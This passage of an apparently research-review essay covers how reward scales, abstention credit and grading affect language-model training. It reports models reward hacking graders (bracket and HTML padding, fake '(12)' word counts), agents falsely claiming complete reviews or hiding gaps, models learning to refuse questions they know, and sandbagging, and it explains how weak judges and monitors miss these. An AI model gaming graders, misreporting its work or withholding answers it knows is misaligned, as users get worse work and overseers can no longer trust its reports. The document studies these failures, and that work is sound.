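A response that ties with the reference earns 0.5, one that leads by 2 points earns 0.88, and one that leads by 5 earns 0.993. The reward cannot exceed 1, so raising an already high score adds little. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, this reward beat seven other remedies and kept working through two passes over the training data. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking if training continues long enough.

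This is probably the same kind of reward as WorldPM's probability of beating a reference, which the chatbot did learn to exploit. The training algorithm may partly explain why the results differ, since Fu and colleagues used PPO, while Zhang and colleagues used GRPO and a closely related algorithm. GRPO can enlarge even the small differences among rewards between 0.993 and 1, but it can't do this when responses receive the same grade.

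A policy can still exploit an easily fooled judge that uses only a few grades. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that graded answers to grade-school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Although the judge had the correct answer to each problem, the policy learned to raise its grade by adding brackets and made-up HTML tags, and its accuracy on the test problems peaked early. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented the worst of this without any change to the grading scale.

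### One contradicted claim and the reward is zero

The strongest results for a two-grade reward come from work on factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) searched the web for documents related to each prompt. During training, a 32-billion-parameter model compared each whole response with the most relevant passages. The response earned 1 if it contradicted none of the passages and 0 otherwise. The continuous alternative, VeriScore, splits a response into claims and rewards the share that the documents support.

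The table shows the percentage of false claims in long answers, averaged over two test sets, and the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which a language model judges the responses.

| Model | Reward | False claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Share of claims supported | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No contradicted claim | 37.5 | 53.9 |
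| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Share of claims supported | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | No contradicted claim | 37.7 | 43.0 |

With the larger model, the two rewards reduced false claims by similar amounts, but Chen and colleagues report that AlpacaEval performance fell by a relative 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with VeriScore. The model trained with VeriScore had learned to make vague statements that were easy to support, or true statements that had little to do with the question.

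A reward for the share of correct claims encourages padding a response with trivial true claims. A response with 2 false claims out of 10 scores 0.8, and adding 10 trivial true claims raises the score to 18/20, or 0.9, without fixing the false ones. Under the binary reward, both versions score 0, and only removing or correcting the false claims helps. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

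The binary reward has its own loophole, because a response that says almost nothing contradicts nothing. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty fixed this. (On short questions, the model could also earn full reward by saying that it didn't know.)

The binary reward and VeriScore differ in more than their grading scales. VeriScore checks claims one at a time and gives no credit for any claim that the documents don't support, whereas the binary reward checks the whole response and penalizes only contradictions. Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, to limit the damage to other abilities, while other runs typically lasted 2,000.

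Two smaller experiments help separate these differences. In one, the same judge model read the same kind of evidence but gave a rating from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. This is the closest test of scale alone, and it favors two grades. But the rating measured how confident the judge was that the response contained no error, so a more assured style could plausibly raise it even if the facts stayed the same. The other experiment converted VeriScore to pass-fail at a threshold of 0.5, and the quality of the policy's answers still suffered. But that threshold passes a response even when almost half of its claims lack support, a much weaker requirement than having no contradictions. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method works because it combines a binary score with a check of the whole response.

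### Changes that two grades hide

Removing detail from a score also removes evidence. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats a pass-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Suppose a judge passes any response that scores above 60 out of 100, and training then doubles every response's distance from 60. Every verdict stays the same, so the verdicts don't show the change. If the judge also had a third grade, for responses between 40 and 60 that partly meet the criterion, a response whose score fell from 45 to 30 would drop from partial credit to a fail.

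| Response | Hidden score before | Hidden score after | Two grades, before and after | Three grades, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| C | 65 | 70 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| D | 75 | 90 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The failing responses got worse and the passing ones got better, but no pass-fail verdict changed. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help, because scores that move directly toward or away from the cutoff never cross it. A third grade makes the change visible because response B drops out of the middle grade. Cole proves that if the hidden scores follow a bell curve and the cutoffs stay fixed, two cutoffs are enough to detect any stretch of this kind, so a fourth grade wouldn't detect any more.

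To test this on real scores, Cole had a judge grade answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria, then altered the distribution of scores for one criterion at a time. All 14 changes were visible with three grades but not with two. With 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected a 1.5-fold stretch in at least 96.5% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test used the exact distributions of grades before and after the change. A real monitor would do worse because it would have to estimate both.

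No grading scale, even a continuous one, can distinguish real progress from a flattering style that raises a model's score on every criterion by as much as real progress would. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies with identical patterns of grades on all seven criteria, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points.

These examples show changes that could go undetected, but there is no evidence that such changes occur naturally. Four searches through training responses found none that went completely undetected in the verdicts. When Cole deliberately rewarded presentation over sound reasoning, the pattern of grades differed from that of ordinary improvement. The statistical model did not fit grades on HealthBench, so it may not apply to medical rubrics.

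Training also creates less incentive for a hidden stretch than for ordinary reward hacking. If no verdict changes, a pass-fail reward doesn't change either, so training doesn't directly reinforce the stretch. The stretch could still arise as a side effect, and a judge using only two grades wouldn't reveal it.

### Choosing the grades

Coarse scores help in training because they leave fewer meaningless differences to exploit, while a third grade helps an auditor see how the failing responses are changing. Three broad grades, such as "not met", "partly met" and "fully met", can work for both if equally good responses usually get the same grade. None of these experiments compared policies trained on two, three and many grades from the same judge, so the case for three rests on combining their results.

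The grades need fixed meanings. Viswanathan and colleagues' groups suit training but not auditing, because the top group contains the best responses to a given prompt in a batch, however good or bad they are. The model could get better or worse while the groups stayed the same. Written definitions avoid this, but each extra grade adds a boundary that has to stay fixed. Cole found signs that the boundaries shifted during training. On one criterion, only 7% of responses received the middle grade, which leaves little data for locating a boundary.

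Cole recommends rewarding the three grades with 0, 0.5 and 1, which brings back the risks of partial credit. If half credit is easy to earn, the designer can give the middle grade no reward but still have the judge record it. Training then uses a pass-fail reward, and the auditor can still see the middle grade.

Before training, a designer can check the scale by writing several equally good responses to the same prompt, in different styles and lengths, and having the judge grade them. If the grades differ, the scale is too fine or the judge is grading style, and a coarser scale will fix only the first problem. During training, the designer should keep some tasks with known answers out of the reward, because only evidence from outside the judge can distinguish real improvement from a style that the judge grades highly on every criterion.

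## Credit for answering "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so, which researchers call abstention. Under a pass-fail reward, abstaining earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so training teaches the model to guess. Giving abstention a reward between those for right and wrong answers has cut wrong answers to short factual questions by more than half, though models sometimes gave fewer right answers too. But this reward can train a model to say "I don't know" when it does know, which is no more honest than guessing.

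### Why guessing wins

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that guessing is never worse than abstaining when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Abstaining always earns 0, while an answer with a chance p of being right earns p on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. When the researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

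Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining. Scores on such benchmarks also influence which models developers choose. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

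### How sure a model should be before it answers

Now suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a. The expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Answering is better when 2p − 1 > a, which means

p > (1 + a) / 2

With a = 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a = 0.4, only if it is more than 70% likely.

A designer can get the same threshold by leaving abstention at 0 and raising the penalty for errors. Subtracting a from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − a turns them into 1, 0 and −(1 + a)/(1 − a). Shifting and rescaling the rewards this way doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes, so both versions produce the same ones.

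| Credit for abstaining, with errors at −1 | Answer only above | Same threshold with abstention at 0 and errors at |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | −0.33 |
| 0 | 50% | −1 |
| 0.4 | 70% | −2.33 |
| 0.8 | 90% | −9 |

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests choosing the penalty by the stakes, such as 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 would require 99% confidence to answer. But the rule describes a model that accurately estimates its chance of being correct and picks the better option. Training only makes some outputs more likely than others, so it may not produce that behavior.

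### Two reward values against three

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared the two kinds of reward using GRPO and CRAG, a set of factual questions. The two-valued reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

In a group of four attempts with two wrong answers and two abstentions, the two-valued reward gives all four −1, so the model learns nothing. The three-valued reward averages −0.5, which gives the abstentions an advantage of 1 and the wrong answers −1. If the group instead has two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward gives the abstention and the wrong answer the same advantage, −1. The three-valued reward gives the abstention −0.30 and the wrong answer −1.51. In general, an abstention that earns 0 has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains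 more wrong answers than right ones, which is the same 50% threshold as before.

Abstention quickly fell to almost nothing under the two-valued reward. Under the three-valued reward, it rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over four test sets; the rest are abstentions.

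| Model | Before training, right / wrong | Two values, right / wrong | Three values, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

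Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. The models didn't abstain at random. Without documents, the Llama model abstained on 48.5% of the questions. If it had picked those at random from the questions that the model trained with the two-valued reward answered, its share of right answers would have fallen by about 18 points instead of 6.

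### When no attempt is right

The third value causes a problem in groups that contain no right answer. The average reward is then always below the reward for abstaining, so every abstention gets a positive advantage. Lowering the credit from 0.5 to 0 or even −0.9 doesn't change that advantage, because the size of the credit cancels in GRPO's formula, as it did with the bonus for programs that merely ran.

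In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that these were the most common groups from which a model can learn whether to abstain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then equal, so it stopped learning and couldn't recover.

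Their remedy has two parts. The first makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group: an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any attempt in the group is right, and 1 if none is. The second part delays most of the pressure to abstain. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary pass-fail reward, under which groups with no right answer have no effect. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward.

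| Reward | Llama, right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Pass-fail | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three fixed values | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL keeps more right answers than the fixed values, but it also leaves more wrong ones, partly because it sets a lower threshold for answering. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, at least one of eight answers will be right 57% of the time, and the reward then treats the question as one the model should answer. With right answers scored as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and wrong answers as −1, KARL still improves on the fixed values in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four test sets). The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scores 2.1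 and the fixed values score 6.8.

When all of the first-stage questions used pass-fail rewards, the model stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage then couldn't bring abstention back because there were no abstentions left to reward.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also make the credit depend on the group's results. After GRPO calculates the advantages, they add 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of right answers among the attempts that gave one. They object that three fixed values set the threshold at 50% for every question. But their adjustment is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so it strengthens the incentive to abstain below 50% and to answer above it, without moving the threshold. In one run of 20 steps, it beat the fixed values on 17 of 31 test sets, close to what chance would give.

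### Silence about things the model knows

A model can also learn to decline questions that it reliably gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* how this can happen when the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them earns less than abstaining on all of them. The model can then raise its reward by becoming less willing to answer anything. Because it uses the same parameters for every question, it also becomes less willing to answer the easy ones.

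Later training does little to correct this, even though the easy questions earn a positive reward. If the model answers with probability P, the update to its willingness to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which almost disappears as P approaches 0. The update from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy contains the same factor, so it weakens too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number toward 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

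The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 held-out questions of a kind it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run where the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, then recovered after about 6,000 more. These runs used RLOO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't have caused the collapse in answering. However, the researchers built the mixture of questions to meet their condition, and the model's first token determined whether it answered or refused, which makes refusal unusually easy.

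That condition may explain why Wei and colleagues saw no collapse. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model was right more often than wrong (48.8% to 43.5%), so answering every question already scored better than abstaining. On Natural Questions it was wrong more often (55.3% to 38.7%). On CRAG without documents, it was also wrong more often than right, by a few points. The trained model abstained on 45% of those questions, compared with 24% when it had documents, but it still didn't collapse, so the condition alone isn't enough to cause collapse.

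With GRPO, once the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right, and the size of the penalty has no effect. A designer who sets the penalty at 4.5 wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but in this situation GRPO trains it to answer when that chance is above 50%.

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

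R = 2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The first term is necessary because the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so earns 0.79 on average from the rest of the formula, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1. With the first term, the honest attempt earns 1.39 and the sabotaged one still earns 1. After training, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

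With this reward, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after the cutoff rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 94% accuracy and answered 98% of questions after the cutoff. A separate component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it isn't known whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

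### How much credit to give

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They varied the reward for "I don't know" while keeping the reward for right answers at 1 and for wrong answers at −1. The table shows the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

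| Credit for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, option offered | 44.8 / 6.6 / 48.6 | 65.4 / 7.3 / 27.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The threshold formula explains the extreme abstention rates. A random guess among four answers earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so at a credit of −0.5 abstaining can't beat guessing, and neither model abstained. At a credit of 0.3, the threshold is 65%. Granite gets fewer than half of the questions right, so if it can't tell which ones it knows, it scores best by declining them all. 100% abstention alone therefore doesn't show whether training collapsed or the model can't tell what it knows.

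The results for Qwen are less encouraging than they look. With a credit of 0, the trained model gave about as many wrong answers as the untrained model that could also answer "I don't know", and ten percentage points fewer right ones. With a credit of 0.3, wrong and right answers both fell by 17 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points may be due to chance.

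On open-ended mathematics, the credit had no effect on abstention, because Granite almost never abstained to begin with and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. Training Granite to imitate examples of "I don't know" before reinforcement learning made it abstain more often, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly. It ended with 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong after reinforcement learning alone.

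Wei and colleagues tested credits of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining on CRAG. Raising the credit from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1. They conclude that 0 is best, but their score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, by about 51.6 to 49.2.

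Stating the payoffs in a prompt does not replace training with them. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that it would get 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. About 42% of the answers it gave were false. Changing the penalty to −100, which should make the model abstain unless it is at least 99% certain, left the false share at about 42%. Raising the credit for abstaining to 40 lowered the false share to 28.5%. The model responded to the credit for abstaining but didn't work out the confidence threshold that the payoffs implied.

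### Whether the caution carries over

Models that learn to abstain on factual questions also abstain more on other tasks, though the evidence covers only tasks with short final answers. After Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model on the factual questions in CRAG, it abstained on 2.7% of GSM8K's math word problems, up from 0.7%. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly.

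The spread was larger and less helpful on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where Gao, Huang and colleagues tested models trained on Natural Questions with three fixed values. The Llama model's abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, which removed 15 points of wrong answers and 11 points of right ones. Qwen lost 6.0 points of right answers and avoided only 3.8 points of wrong ones, hardly better than declining at random. It had learned to abstain more often, but not when to abstain on this kind of task. KARL did less damage, removing 1.8 points of the Llama model's right answers and 7.4 points of its wrong ones.

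The habit of always answering also spreads to other tasks. Pass-fail training on the same factual questions reduced abstention to 0.1% or less on both reasoning tests. Ravikumar cites two related findings. Training on GSM8K, which involved no tools, made models more likely to call tools they didn't have. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining when they should, averaged over two pairs of models.

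## Honesty about unfinished work

An agent that leaves a task unfinished can admit it or hide it, just as a model that doesn't know an answer can abstain or guess. Overclaiming means reporting work as done when the agent's own record shows it was not. In a 2026 test of twelve models, most agents that left part of a review undone either overclaimed or didn't mention the gap. Partial credit makes honesty easier to enforce, because an honest agent keeps the reward for what it finished, but someone still has to check the report. Developers can also reward an honest account separately from the work. Early results are good, though a model can admit a failure in that account and still hide it from the user.

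### Reviews that stop early

Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to go through 80 files and fix what it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11 of them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how common this is with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet 240 mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task had at least 100 files, but together they fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The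 prompts did not pressure the agents to lie and asked each one to report how it had scoped its review.

Software then searched each agent's record for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the record, so an agent could get full marks by reading a single such line from every file. For the incomplete reviews, a judge model compared the final report with the list of untouched files. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers had also planted one to four serious defects in each set of files.

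| Outcome | Share of runs (%) | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 13.3 | 76.8 |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 35.9 | 58.2 |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, which may account for some of the difference. But skipping relevant lines clearly matters, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete at least did not mislead readers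 about it, but they missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot.

The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, and the way models misled readers varied as much as the rate. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

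In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are separate agents that the main agent starts and directs. With 600 runs in each condition, requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because delegation left fewer reviews incomplete and not because it made the agents more honest about the gaps.

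The rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably elicit overclaiming, so Smyth and colleagues built larger ones with evidence spread across several files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary programming using conversation logs that developers had chosen to share. They compared the claims in 435 sampled work reports with the agent's earlier actions. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. This standard is broader than OverclaimBench's because it also includes wrong counts and unproven diagnoses.

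To see what kinds of mistaken claims agents make, the researchers separately collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | "Done", after the agent sent its changes to the wrong repository |
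| Misreported observations | 13.3 | 14 pending to-do items, when the directory held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4 | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | A new fix "deployed and healthy", when the health check was for an older version |

Agents overstated their success in several ways. In 110 claims, part of the required work was missing. In 71, the program failed under a condition that the agent had said it would handle, and in 56, the agent treated a limited check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent ran a 19-millisecond startup test of a plugin with a stand-in for the real software and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next try.

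The sample includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so the mix of categories may differ among errors that nobody caught. Still, many of the reports described real edits and tests that had passed. An agent can do most of a task well, earn a high pass rate and still mislead the user about the rest.

False claims of success are easy to count when a program can inspect the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the simulated apps in AppWorld. Agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

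### Why training might reward looking finished

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. Greenblatt blames the grading of hard-to-check tasks, where a visible failure lowers the reward but a skipped part may go unnoticed. Greenblatt suspects that this grading produces a collection of habits, without a single goal or deliberate sabotage behind them.

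The essay's evidence is one person's experience, but some of it is specific. The agent tended to skip the harder parts, where a program couldn't easily check the result. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it usually answered at once that it had not, so it could recognize the gap but hadn't volunteered it. In one setup, the agent had to state in writing that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes wrote this when it hadn't completed the checklist.

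Some of this behavior could come from a different flaw in training. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, and Greenblatt notes that training may have penalized long attempts or cut them off. That would explain why an agent stops early, but not why it claims to have finished. Two researchers told Nolan that developers train models to save computing power, which can lead the models to do less than users asked.

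Better evidence comes from what graders reward. Advani found that language models acting as judges treat confident closing language as a sign of completion. Models can learn to exploit this, as in the rubric experiments where they began to write that they had followed every instruction. Yang and colleagues cite another case, Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to predict tool output learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. OpenAI has also blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

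Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents stopped after little exploration. We would expect the opposite if overclaiming came from tasks that are too hard to finish or check. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that overclaiming could arise without any grader being fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model could then learn to make the claim whether or not it had done the work, and this would show only when real tasks became tedious. In that case, better graders wouldn't help unless developers also added tasks that take more effort to finish.

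OverclaimBench can't distinguish between these explanations, because it tests finished products and doesn't vary their training. Researchers could test the explanations directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks, grading some copies on the final report alone and others on both the report and the record of the agent's work.

### What a false claim has to cost

A simple illustrative model shows how partial credit changes the incentive to overclaim. Suppose an agent has finished a share s of its task. If it claims to have finished everything, the grader misses the false claim with probability u and gives the full reward of 1. If the grader notices, it rewards only the finished work and subtracts a penalty c.

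Under pass-fail, unfinished work is worth nothing, so an honest report earns 0. A false one earns on average

u × 1 + (1 − u) × (0 − c)

Honesty pays better when this is below 0, which means

c > u / (1 − u)

With partial credit, an honest report earns s, and a false one earns on average

u × 1 + (1 − u) × (s − c)

Honesty now pays better when

c > u(1 − s) / (1 − u)

If the agent has done 80% of the task and the grader misses 30% of false claims, making overclaiming worse than honesty on average requires a penalty for caught claims above 0.43 under pass-fail, but only above 0.086 with partial credit. Without a penalty, overclaiming raises the agent's expected reward under both, because the agent gains when the grader misses the claim and loses nothing when the grader catches it.

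| False claims missed | Pass-fail | Partial credit, 80% done | Partial credit, 20% done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.086 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 1.80 | 7.20 |

Partial credit multiplies the necessary penalty by the unfinished share, 1 − s, so it helps most when the agent has nearly finished and very little when it has barely started. If an agent reads a tenth of the files and claims a complete review, partial credit lowers the necessary penalty by only 10%, even though this is among the worst cases for the user.

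Checking for false claims can make up for a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 under pass-fail, honesty earns more reward on average than a false claim only if the grader misses fewer than one in six false claims. With partial credit and 80% of the work done, the grader can miss up to half.

How many false claims a grader misses depends on what information it has. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the agent's record. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, while the same model with a one-line instruction to look for them caught 60%. If a grader missed only 13%, a penalty of 0.15 would be enough under pass-fail, and 0.03 would be enough with partial credit for 80% of the work. But about one in eleven of the detector's alarms was false, so it would also penalize some honest agents. These figures come from agents that had not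 trained against the detector, and training against it could teach them to evade it.

The calculation assumes that the grader measures the finished share itself. If partial credit instead comes from the agent's own checklist, it directly rewards overclaiming. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) includes an example in which an agent has to match orders with delivery records, and part of its score depends on which orders it marks as complete. If it reconciles three of six orders but marks all six complete, it scores 1.0, although a corrected version of the score gives it 0.5.

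Under GRPO, the size of a penalty can cancel out, just as the size of a bonus can. If three attempts at a task fail, report it honestly and earn 0, and the grader penalizes a fourth for overclaiming, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 10.

A designer also has to decide what counts as a false claim. A penalty that applies only to explicit statements would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reviews, because it would not cover omissions. The grader has to treat an undisclosed gap like a false claim.

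Finally, partial credit may still lead an honest agent to stop early, because completing the last 20% of a task adds only 0.2 to its reward, compared with 1 under pass-fail.

### Scoring the report separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes the penalty for honesty instead of increasing the penalty for lying. After the model answers, it receives an instruction to write a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists everything the answer should have done, judges whether the answer did each one, and mentions any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for honesty and completeness.

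The confession's score never changes the reward for the answer. If a coding agent cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps the reward for the test and earns another for the admission. The choice between pass-fail grading and partial credit for the work therefore doesn't affect the confession.

The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so the method depends on honesty being the easier way to satisfy it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give the example of a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader and so has the higher expected reward. Even if a false confession also fools its judge half the time, a true one can point to the exact line where the model cheated. That should convince the judge more than half the time, because it is easier to confirm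 one fault that the model has pointed out than to search an answer for every possible fault.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong in the total. If it had misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of the cases where it misbehaved.

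The most informative experiment deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. The same judge also trained the model to confess, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. So a grader that is too weak to train good work can still train honest reports. But a wrong word count is easy to admit and verify, so the result may not carry over to subtler failures.

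Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to call the misbehavior a failure instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, the training changed little. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, here to avoid a score that would prevent its release. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't explain why.

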